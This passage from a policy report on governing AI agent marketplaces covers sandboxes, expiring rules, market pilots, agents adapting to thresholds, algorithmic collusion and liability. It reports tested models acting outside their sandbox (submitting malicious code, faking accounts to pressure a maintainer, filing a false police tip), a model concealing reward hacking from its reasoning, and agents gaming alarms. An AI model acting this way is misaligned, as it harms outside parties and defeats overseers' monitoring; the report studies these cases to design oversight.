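They would prefer a sandbox that people design, with a boundary that lets some things through. For example, agents could trade in their own currency, which owners could exchange for ordinary money only under certain controls. If prices inside the sandbox collapsed, owners might lose what they had put in, but the collapse would be less likely to spread to banks and shops. A regulator could require agents for high-risk uses to pass through a sealed sandbox first.

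Tomašev and colleagues write that a permanently sealed economy would be useless because agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. Sealing a test also makes it less informative. A test with imaginary goods can show how agents bargain, but not what a real shop does when a thousand of them return their purchases on the same day. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, calls this tension the leakage problem and recommends trying several market designs, beginning with narrow uses that are easy to control.

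No single participant can enforce the boundary for the whole market. If 999 companies send their agents' payments through a checked gateway and one connects its agents directly to its bank account, payments can still leave the market unchecked through that company.

### When a test reaches the outside world

In 2026 two organizations found that AI models under test had acted on real outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported one case that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a July test with internet access enabled, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted and replayed the scenario to study what had gone wrong.

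The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police complained that detecting and reporting the incident had taken two months. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal.

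In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents similar escapes but makes the evaluations less realistic, because they can no longer show how a model behaves on the live internet. Copies of websites can partly replace live access, but only for sites that someone thought to copy. These cases also show that sandboxes need their own monitoring, since the people running a test may not notice that it has reached outside the sandbox.

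### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and may involve no technical barrier. A firm tries a new product under a regulator's supervision, often on a limited number of real customers and sometimes under relaxed rules. Britain's FCA opened an early one in 2016. In a 2017 review, it reported that about 90% of the firms in the first group had moved toward a wider launch after their tests.

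*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, a later study by the economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that had not entered, and were more likely to survive. The FCA picks the firms it admits, so some of them might have done well anyway, but the researchers reduced this problem by using differences in when firms entered. The results are good evidence that the sandbox helps young companies, but not that it protects the public, because money raised and survival don't measure harm to customers.

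In 2025 the FCA introduced AI Live Testing, in which firms try AI systems in real use with the regulator's support. The first participants included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA also runs a technical sandbox, where firms can experiment with data and computing power before they approach real customers. Live testing should give better evidence about how customers respond. But because each firm brings its own system, the tests can more easily show that one bank's agent gives poor advice than how several banks' agents affect one another.

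The European Union's AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the Act's duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk AI systems and 2 August 2028 for others. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, firms there will have only four months to test a system before the December 2027 duties apply. Firms that follow the agreed testing plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but remain liable for damage they cause to others.

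A regulator could use such a sandbox to test how agents interact by admitting agents from ten firms at once and having them trade with one another. The regulator would have to overcome the firms' reluctance to expose their agents to competitors, and the agents would still meet far fewer firms than on the open internet. But the regulator could stop the trial, change the mix of agents and run it again, as the BIS plans to do in simulation. It would also see how real customers react.

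## Can rules be written to expire and be revised?

A regulator running a trial of AI agents can stop it, change the rules and start again. Legislators can do much the same with an ordinary law by passing it for a few years and then deciding whether to keep it. They need less foresight at the start, provided they learn something before the law expires and still have the power to act on what they learn.

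### Rule-making as a cycle

Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, described what they saw as a new form of government, in which local bodies try different solutions and share what they learn. It is now usually called experimentalist governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, set it out as a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies, together with outside groups that have a stake in the matter, agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress.
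2. Local bodies pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly and compare them with the results of others who tried different methods.
4. The participants revise the goals, measures and procedures, and the cycle begins again.

Marketplaces for AI agents could, for example, agree that every owner must be able to stop an agent quickly. One marketplace might build a central off switch, while another might make each agent renew its permission every minute. Both would report how long it took to stop an agent, and the slower one would have to explain the delay or adopt the better method. The marketplaces could agree on this rule before knowing which design works.

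De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, illustrate the cycle with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. When it came into force in 1989, governments agreed that certain chemicals threatened the ozone layer but had not settled how great the danger was or whether industry could find substitutes. They set a first timetable for phasing out the chemicals and planned to reassess it every four years. Committees of regulators and industrial users visited factories, tested substitutes and reported on progress. Where no substitute existed, they could grant an exemption or more time.

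According to Sabel and Zeitlin, this approach suits problems that nobody knows in advance how to solve and where no single party can impose a solution. De Burca and colleagues add that the parties must agree on basic principles, that groups outside government usually have to help, and that refusing to cooperate must lead to an outcome none of the parties wants, which they call a penalty default. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol, for instance, faced restrictions on trade in the chemicals it controls.

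A marketplace that refused to report how quickly it could stop agents might similarly have to accept a strict limit on the agents' spending. But nobody on the open internet has the authority to impose that limit. The treaty also regulated something easy to count, since countries could report how much of each chemical they produced.

### The case for and against expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Constitution, for example, allows Congress to fund the army for only two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it forces legislators to debate the army again in front of their voters (Gersen, 2007, *Temporary Legislation*).

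Gersen argues that temporary laws are most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong. When such a law comes up for renewal, legislators can use what they have learned since passing it, and the alarm that follows a new danger has had time to fade. A temporary law is easier to pass the first time, but its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws take less effort overall.

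Ranchordás (2015), in *The Innovation State*, recommends sunset clauses for fast-changing technologies because their rules soon become obsolete. She supports experimenting with rules only when the uncertainty is about which rule is best, not about risks to public health or safety. For risky technologies that have not yet arrived, she suggests a "sunrise clause", so that developers know in advance which safety measures they will have to consider.

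Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that laws should normally have no expiry date, partly because legislators can extract favors from lobbyists each time a law comes up for renewal. Suppose a tax break is worth $1 million a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's. By a formula Gersen gives, a permanent break is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or $10 million, to the industry, and a three-year break 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or $2.71 million. The industry would offer less for the shorter break, but it would have to seek renewal every three years.

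Kysar also objects that people cannot plan around a law that may soon expire. A company might put off buying software to log its agents' actions if the logging rule could lapse next year. She considers these objections weaker when a temporary law is an experiment or a response to an emergency.

An expiry date also changes what happens when legislators cannot agree. Let b be the probability that a law turns out to be bad, H the harm if a bad law stays in force, and G the harm if a good law lapses. Suppose legislators have the same chance, m, of mustering a majority to repeal a bad permanent law as to renew a good temporary one. The expected loss is (1 − m)bH for the permanent law and (1 − m)(1 − b)G for the temporary one, so the temporary law is better when

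bH > (1 − b)G.

The chance of deadlock affects a permanent law and an expiring one equally, so it doesn't change which is better. If a law has a 30% chance of being bad and both mistakes do equal harm, it should be permanent. If keeping a bad law does three times as much harm as losing a good one, it should expire. Losing a good safeguard like a circuit breaker does great harm, because the market would have no breaker once the rule lapsed. Such a rule needs a review date, after which it continues unless someone changes it.

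### What happens when the date arrives

In 1976 Colorado passed a law under which state agencies would close unless the legislature reviewed them and voted to keep them. About half the American states adopted some version of this law. Gersen explains that the idea soon fell out of favor because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1982 that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. One study did find that Tennessee's legislators reviewed agencies more than before, but more reviews do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

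Congress sometimes chooses expiry dates for reasons unrelated to learning. A tax cut that ends after a few years looks cheaper in official estimates, which count only the years before it expires. Kysar cites congressional lists of 18 federal tax provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 due to expire in 2010. At the end of 2010, Congress extended several of the most important provisions.

Other expiry dates have led to real decisions. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance law, after the attacks of September 2001, and argued intensely before renewing most of its expiring provisions in 2006. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. An expiry date can force a vote, but legislators will know more by then only if someone has been collecting evidence.

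### Market safeguards that began as pilots

The price bands for single American shares started in April 2013 as a one-year pilot. The SEC did not make them permanent until six years later, when it approved the eighteenth amendment to the plan. Some of the earlier amendments only moved the expiry date. Others corrected faults that the exchanges had learned about during the pilot, including the way trading restarted after the many halts in August 2015.

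The present triggers for market-wide halts also began as a pilot in 2013. The exchanges kept extending the pilot, even though nearly seven years passed without a halt to study. The SEC did not make the rule permanent until March 2022, after the working group had studied the four halts of March 2020.

This long wait was likely from the start. One day with halts between 1988 and 2019 is a rate of about one in 31 years. If such days come at random at that rate, the chance that a three-year pilot includes none is

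e^(−3/31) ≈ 91%.

A fixed review date works well for a rule that is used every day, but a rule that is used once in a generation will probably come up for review before there is enough evidence to judge it.

### The Tick Size Pilot

Both safeguards eventually covered almost the whole market, which left few shares for comparison. The SEC designed the Tick Size Pilot differently. A tick is the smallest step between two prices, and for most American shares it has been one cent since 2001. Some people blamed this small tick for a fall in the number of young companies going public. They argued that a larger tick would widen spreads, giving market makers more reason to trade small companies' shares and pay for research on them. At Congress's urging, the SEC ordered a test of a five-cent tick.

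Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) describes how the exchanges chose 2,399 shares in companies worth up to $3 billion and sorted them by company value, share price and trading volume. They drew at random from each category to fill three test groups of 400 shares each, so that the groups would start out alike. The other 1,199 shares formed the control group and kept the one-cent tick.

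In Group 1, traders had to quote prices in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between. In Group 2, most trades also had to take place in five-cent steps. Group 3 added a "trade-at" rule, which generally stopped a trading venue from matching the best displayed price unless it was displaying that price itself. The new ticks took effect in October 2016. The table shows how each group changed from the months before the pilot to the end of 2017:

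| Group | Shares waiting at the best prices | Quoted spread | Daily trading volume | Market makers' profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | +25% | +1% | +20% | +9% |
| Group 1 | +335% | +14% | −3% | +45% |
| Group 2 | +369% | +14% | +8% | +17% |
| Group 3 | +471% | +24% | +18% | +38% |

Volume in the control group grew by 20%, perhaps because of the market rally after the 2016 presidential election, while Group 3's grew by 18%. Without the control group, Group 3's growth would have looked like a success.

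The number of waiting shares increased partly because orders that had been spread over five one-cent steps now had to wait at a single price. Rosenblatt Securities also counted all the shares waiting within five or ten cents of the best price. By that measure, Group 3 had clearly gained, but Groups 1 and 2 had little more than the control group.

The wider tick had opposite effects on different shares. For Group 1 shares that had started with very narrow spreads, the average spread nearly tripled, from 26 to 74 basis points. An investor who pays half the spread on a $10,000 purchase would have paid $37 instead of $13. Spreads that had been around ten cents or more narrowed by 17%, compared with 2% in the control group. A single tick for all small companies was therefore a poor idea, which averages across all shares would not have shown.

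*Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* reports that market makers' daily profits in the test shares rose by about 40%, a modest gain for a tick five times as large. The pilot did not attract more market makers. It could hardly test the original hope of attracting companies to the stock market, because a company would be listed for many years and everyone knew the wider tick would last only two. The five-cent tick ended on schedule in the autumn of 2018, without requiring a vote to repeal it.

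The experiment was slow, taking four years from order to assessment. The SEC ordered it in June 2014. The SEC (2015) then postponed the start because the exchanges did not yet have rules for collecting the data and firms had not been able to test their systems. The assessment appeared in July 2018.

A similar pilot for AI agents would have to assign whole marketplaces to each rule, because agents in the same marketplace affect one another. Suppose a regulator picks five of ten marketplaces at random for a new rule. If the rule makes no difference, the chance that those five are the best five is 1 in 252. A pilot with ten marketplaces could therefore detect a large effect, but probably not a small one.

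### Postponed rules for AI

The Digital Omnibus delayed the EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months, to December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI built into products that have their own safety laws by a year, to August 2028. A major reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

The extra time may produce better standards. But the postponed duties include keeping logs, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents, so evidence about how these systems behave in use will also come later. By contrast, the Tick Size Pilot required exchanges to collect data from the six months before any tick changed. The EU could have kept the reporting duties on schedule and postponed the rest, though companies would then have had to start reporting before the standards were finished.

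Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on changes, legislators moved the date to the end of June 2026. The delay gave them time to find out what companies and consumer groups wanted, but they could not learn from it how well the law worked, because it had not yet applied to anyone.

Utah used a sunset clause instead. Its 2024 law, which requires businesses to disclose some uses of AI, was due to expire in May 2025. That spring the legislature narrowed the duty to disclose and extended the law to July 2027. Utah's companies had at least been subject to the law before legislators revised it, although a year is a short time to gather evidence.

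Even a review done on time may be too slow. Anthropic released versions of its Claude Opus model in May, August and November 2025 and in February 2026, about three months apart. The EU's AI Act calls for a full review by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years also passed between the SEC's order for the Tick Size Pilot and the assessment. At Anthropic's pace, 16 new versions would appear in four years.

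Some parts of AI law are reviewed more often. Every year, the European Commission must consider whether to change the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. A 2025 California law covers the developers of "frontier" models, which it defines partly by the amount of computing used to train them. From January 2027, a state department must advise each year whether to update that definition. Definitions suit annual review because they go out of date quickly and legislators can change them without reopening the whole law.

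### Events instead of dates

A rule can also be written to change when a measured quantity changes. In 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent tick for shares with narrow spreads. According to Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*, each share's home exchange is to recalculate the tick twice a year from the share's average spread. If the average from January to March is 1.5 cents or less, the share gets the half-cent tick in May. If the average from July to September is wider than that, the share returns to a one-cent tick in November. This avoids the Tick Size Pilot's mistake of imposing one tick on very different shares, and nobody has to vote on each change.

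But the SEC has not yet put the rule into effect. It first postponed compliance to November 2026, although a court had already rejected a challenge to the rule. It then postponed compliance again, to November 2027, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules*.

A rule can instead require a review after an event that people can learn from, and leave them to decide whether to change it. Under the permanent rule for American market-wide halts, the exchanges must study every halt and report to the SEC within six months. They must also consider changes after any fall of more than 5%, which happens more often than a halt.

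Event triggers make it harder for people to know which rules will apply next year. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (2025) judges conditional clauses by how well people can predict the rules, which lawyers call legal certainty. The European Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final amendment kept only the dates, so companies can plan around them whether or not the standards are ready.

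A rule for agent marketplaces could require a review within 30 days of any incident in which agents belonging to more than 100 owners had to be stopped, and a review every year regardless. The yearly review would be needed because some harms, such as a slow leak of customers' data, might never lead anyone to stop an agent. Marketplaces would also have to report incidents to someone outside, since a marketplace that decided for itself whether an incident had occurred could avoid the review by not disclosing it.

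## What happens when learning agents adapt to the safeguards?

Reviews help when a rule turns out to be wrong. But a rule can also be right at first and go wrong later, because the agents it governs learn from it.

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). In older data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so some economists thought a government could keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation. But workers who expect higher inflation ask for higher wages, employers then have less reason to hire, and the old pattern disappears. The Lucas critique is that a pattern found under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adjust their decisions. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, similarly holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities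 use it for control.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, applies Goodhart's law to value-at-risk, a common limit on trading. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on no more than, say, one day in a hundred, and it does not reflect how large the loss is on that day. A portfolio that loses $1 million on two days in a hundred has a value-at-risk of $1 million. One that loses $100 million on one day in two hundred has a value-at-risk of zero, although its average loss is 25 times as large. A program that maximizes profit within such a limit may drift toward the second portfolio without any intent to deceive.

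Economists usually respond to the Lucas critique by modeling people's goals and constraints, which change less than their behavior. Brunnermeier argues that this is much harder with AI agents. They adapt to announced policies faster than people do, nobody can reliably translate what a model has learned into human terms, and a new prompt or more training can change its behavior. A regulator who has studied agents under one rule can't assume they will behave the same way under the next.

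### An alarm that falls silent

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 selling agents. Its records show that 950 of them send about 40 messages an hour, while 50 faulty ones send 400. The marketplace announces that it will suspend any agent that sends more than 100 an hour. Applied to the past records, this rule would have caught every faulty agent and no others.

The owners reward their agents for sales, and more messages bring more sales. Before the rule, owners didn't know how many messages would get an agent banned, so they kept the number low. Now they know that 99 is safe, and further training favors agents that send 99:

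| | Before the rule | After the agents adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sending more than 100 messages an hour | 50 | 0 |
| Total messages an hour | 58,000 | 99,000 |

The alarm no longer goes off, but total activity has risen by 71%. The agents need no information about the alarm for this to happen, because training keeps whatever behavior sells the most without leading to a suspension. Some of the increase might have happened anyway as the agents improved, but the alarm would not have detected that increase either.

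The rule still limits traffic, because 1,000 agents can't send more than 100,000 messages an hour without some being suspended. But it no longer helps identify faulty agents, because one that sends 99 messages now looks like all the others.

Investors who sell early because they expect a halt are also adapting to a known threshold. Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could go further and set off halts on purpose to shut out rivals.

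### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Competition is also a safeguard, because sellers who can undercut one another keep prices down without anyone having to forecast what they will do. The law protects competition mainly by banning agreements between rivals, but learning programs can end up charging high prices without making an agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two sellers, each run by a program that chose among 15 prices and could see both sellers' last prices. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. For each situation and each price, the program keeps an estimate of future profit, which it updates after every round:

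new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. The programs began with no information about the market and no instruction to cooperate, yet their profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In a typical set-up, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

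The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is also how human cartels keep their members from cutting prices.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. After stations adopted it, their profit margins rose by about 9% on average, but only where they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

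This is the best evidence from outside the laboratory, but it is indirect. The researchers could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred its use from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They also could not see how the software worked.

### The same pattern in trading

Traders who know something about a share's value face a similar temptation. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by $1. If each buys 2,500 shares, each makes $12,500. But either could make about $14,060 by buying 3,750 instead, which would cut the other's profit to about $9,380. If each buys the most profitable amount given what the other buys, each buys about 3,330 shares and makes only about $11,110. Both traders make more if both hold back, but the price then ends up $5 below the true value instead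 of $3.33, so other investors learn less from it.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning programs would hold back in this way. According to Yang's (2025) discussion of the paper, their simulation repeats a standard model of informed trading indefinitely, with Q-learning programs as the traders. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent.

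Goldstein (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens, depending on how much random trading there is. When there is little, the programs can tell from the price whether someone has traded too aggressively, and they learn to retaliate. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial intelligence".

When there is a lot of random trading, retaliation is impractical because nobody can tell who caused a price move. The programs still hold back, but because of a flaw in how they learn, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose an aggressive trade earns either 40 or −20 with equal chances, or 10 on average, while a cautious trade always earns 8. A program with α = 0.5 that considers only the current round starts with correct estimates of 10 and 8, so it trades aggressively. One bad result lowers the first estimate to

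0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5.

The program switches to cautious trades. If it no longer experiments, it never corrects its estimate of −5 for the trade it abandoned, which was too low. It would have corrected an estimate that was too high, because it would have kept making that trade. When all the programs share this bias, they all become too cautious and earn more than they would by competing.

Goldstein finds that both kinds of collusion make the market less liquid and prices less informative. Both also differ from agents acting alike only because they use similar models, since each colluding program's behavior depends on what it has learned from trading with the others.

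Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents more recent research by the same group, on programs that plan ahead. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* outlines the model, which includes investors who buy after prices rise, arbitrageurs who would normally bet against a bubble but can trade only limited amounts, and a few well-informed speculators. The speculators learn to buy together, which draws in the investors who follow prices, and then to sell together. This creates a bubble followed by a sharp fall. A circuit breaker triggered by falling prices might do little to prevent the harm, because the speculators could already have sold much of what they held.

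### How far the laboratory results reach

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and the programs had none. The objection matters for the law, but a customer who pays too much loses the same amount with or without an agreement.

A more serious doubt is whether programs would learn this behavior in real markets. In a typical set-up, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on their prices. At one round a minute, that would take more than a year and a half, during which the rivals and the market would have to stay much the same. Companies can train programs in simulations first, but in the real market the programs would meet rivals they had not trained with.

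The type of AI also matters. Brunnermeier cites research in which Q-learning programs coordinated better than language models, whose behavior was more varied and less predictable. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached high prices in a simulated market. The results so far show that learning agents can weaken competition without communicating, but not how often they do so in practice.

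The remedy may depend on how the agents came to collude. Brunnermeier suggests batch auctions, random auction times and less detailed public price data. These should weaken the first kind of collusion by making it harder to see who stopped colluding and to retaliate quickly. But Goldstein's second kind needs no retaliation and appears when prices are noisy, so hiding information might replace the first kind with the second. Brunnermeier also suggests requiring a variety of trading systems, which could help with the second kind if the systems really have different biases.

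### A penalty that changed what a model disclosed

Google found a related problem inside a single model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning.

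Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

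(1.26 × 0.364) / 0.112 ≈ 4.1.

A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run, and not part of any model Google released.

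In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake of training against a model's reasoning more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood Research warns that developers may then miss misbehavior, or take deliberate misbehavior for an accident, and that later models trained on such reasoning could inherit the problem.

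The marketplace in the earlier example made a similar mistake. It suspended every agent that set off its alarm, which in effect trained the agents to avoid the alarm. It could instead use some signals only to decide what staff investigate, and base penalties on the harm staff find. Agents could still learn from those penalties which behavior attracts attention, but more slowly.

### Should thresholds be public?

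Financial markets publish their main thresholds. A firm that buys during a crash needs to know whether its trade will stand, and investors need to know when they will be able to sell. Tomašev and colleagues recommend more secrecy for agent marketplaces, with the details of monitoring and oversight withheld from every agent so that agents can't game them.

If the marketplace in the example had kept its threshold secret, its agents would have moved to 99 messages more slowly. But agents can adapt without being told the number, because training needs only a record of which behavior ended in a suspension. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to work out any rule that an authority applies consistently, even one it never announces. If so, secrecy delays adaptation but doesn't prevent it. Secrecy also favors large owners, since someone with 10,000 agents sees far more suspensions than someone with one.

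Secrecy causes other problems. An honest owner can't tell how to comply and can't show that a suspension was a mistake. Outsiders can't check whether a threshold is sensible, and even Citigroup's own staff left a loosened threshold in place for two years. One company can hide a threshold from its own agents, but secrecy is harder when companies share a marketplace under agreed rules, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance, because the companies need to know what they are agreeing to.

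The market evidence doesn't settle the question. Clapham found that traders behaved much the same near published and unpublished thresholds. But that finding covers only short interruptions in single shares, where traders had little to gain from knowing the exact threshold. Brunnermeier's argument describes a deliberately pessimistic scenario and isn't based on an experiment.

Tax offices offer a sensible compromise by publishing their rules and penalties but not how they choose which returns to audit. A marketplace could likewise publish its limits, the consequences of breaking them and how to appeal, but keep secret the patterns that prompt its staff to investigate.

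### Random thresholds and random inspections

Brunnermeier argues that the only uncertainty agents can't learn their way out of is genuine randomness within announced bounds. Suppose the marketplace draws a new threshold every hour, anywhere from 20 to 100 messages with equal probability, and cancels that hour's sales for any agent that exceeds it. An agent that sends m messages, where m is between 20 and 100, keeps its sales with probability (100 − m)/80. If sales are proportional to messages, its expected sales are proportional to

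m(100 − m)/80.

This is highest at 50 messages, so agents that learn the rule will send 50, and the total will fall from 99,000 to 50,000. But an agent sending 50 messages still exceeds the threshold in three of every eight hours, so the marketplace cancels many harmless sales. A published limit of 50 would produce the same total without cancelling any. Random thresholds are therefore a poor way to limit activity, and ordinary agents would set off most of the alarms.

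Randomness is more useful for choosing which agents to inspect. If staff inspect 20 of the 1,000 agents at random each hour, the chance that an agent escapes inspection for n hours is 0.98^n, so it has a 38% chance of being inspected within a day and a 97% chance within a week. An agent can't reduce that chance by sending fewer messages. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so inspectors should look at records of what an agent has already done instead of giving it a new task.

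At ten minutes each, 480 random inspections a day would take 80 hours of work. Inspections are also too slow to stop harm that spreads in minutes, so the marketplace also needs limits that act immediately.

### Limits that every agent can reach

A hard limit does not depend on a signal that agents can learn to avoid, but the rule-maker should set it assuming that every agent will reach it. If the marketplace can safely handle 60,000 messages an hour, it should limit each of its 1,000 agents to 60. A limit of 100 looks safe only because most agents used to send 40.

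The limit should also apply to something close to the harm. Limiting the number of messages does little if the problem is how much buyers have to read, since agents could learn to write longer messages. A cap on the money an agent can lose is harder to satisfy without reducing the harm.

Brunnermeier similarly favors strict, simple rules because a finely tuned rule gives a better-informed opponent more details to exploit. He admits that such rules are a retreat, since they restrict good and bad risks alike. In the example, a limit of 60 would block some useful messages from agents that had never caused trouble.

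Alarms remain useful for finding problems that nobody thought to limit, but they need regular checks, which the marketplace can do through its random inspections. Suppose inspectors find 40 harmful agents in January, 36 of which had set off the alarm, and another 40 in June, only ten of which had. The alarm's detection rate has dropped from 90% to 25%, but someone who only counted alarms could mistake the decrease for a fall in the number of harmful agents.

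How often a marketplace should revise an alarm depends on how quickly agents adapt to it. If owners retrain their agents every week and the agents need a month to adapt, an alarm revised once a year works for about one month in twelve. The marketplace could revise it every month, but each new version would need testing, and honest owners would get more false alarms while staff adjusted it.

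## Can liability after the harm replace foresight before it?

A marketplace could make owners pay for any harm their agents cause and let them decide how to prevent it, instead of revising its alarms every month. Tort law, which governs when people must compensate those they harm, already works this way. The marketplace would not have to set a message limit that agents could learn to stay under. But this works only if owners expect to pay and can work out what to do about the risk.

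### How having to pay changes behavior

In the standard economic model of accidents, a company spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes harm h, the expected cost to everyone together is

x + p(x)h.

The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. Suppose a company's agent could cause $100 million of harm:

| Spending on precautions | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Total |
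|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | 0.2% | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| $900,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The company should spend $500,000, because spending another $400,000 would save only $100,000 more.

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Its expected cost is the total in the last column, so it spends $500,000. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. If a court would set that standard at $500,000, the company can spend that much and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay $1 million. It again spends $500,000, but the victims bear the remaining $200,000 of expected harm.

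Strict liability is easier for a court to apply than negligence, because the court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was, not which precautions were worth taking given what the company could have known. Strict liability also affects how many agents a company runs. If one more agent would earn $150 but cause $200 of expected harm even with due care, a careful company would run it under negligence, because it wouldn't have to pay for the harm, but not under strict liability.

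### Liability or rules in advance

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. The first is knowledge, which favors liability when the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator would. An agent's owner usually knows more than a regulator about its tools and tasks, but neither knows how thousands of agents will react to one another.

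Liability also tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with cases where someone has suffered harm, while a regulator also has to supervise owners who cause no harm. But a lawsuit over the actions of a thousand agents could be very expensive.

The other two factors, whether victims will sue and whether the injurer can pay, tend to favor regulation. If an agent overcharges a million customers by $3 each, its owner gains $3 million, but few customers would sue over $3. Victims of a data leak may never learn whose agent leaked the data. If a company expects to pay for only one in five of the harms it causes, a $100 million harm costs it $20 million on average, so it takes too little care.

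Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, a formal model published the same year, finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators know too little to set exactly the right rules, and liability is a weaker deterrent when those who cause harm might escape paying for it. For agents, this suggests combining a few firm limits with liability for the harm those limits fail to prevent.

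### Owners who cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. In the example, spending $500,000 reduces the expected harm by $800,000. But a company with $20 million in assets would lose at most $20 million, so the precaution saves it only

(1% − 0.2%) × $20 million = $160,000.

The company therefore doesn't take the precaution. Under strict liability, it would take it only if it had at least $62.5 million to lose ($500,000 / 0.008).

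Negligence works slightly better here, because a careful company owes nothing. Spending $500,000 on care removes the 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile for a company with more than $50 million. A company with $55 million would take care under negligence but not under strict liability. One with $20 million would not take care under either rule.

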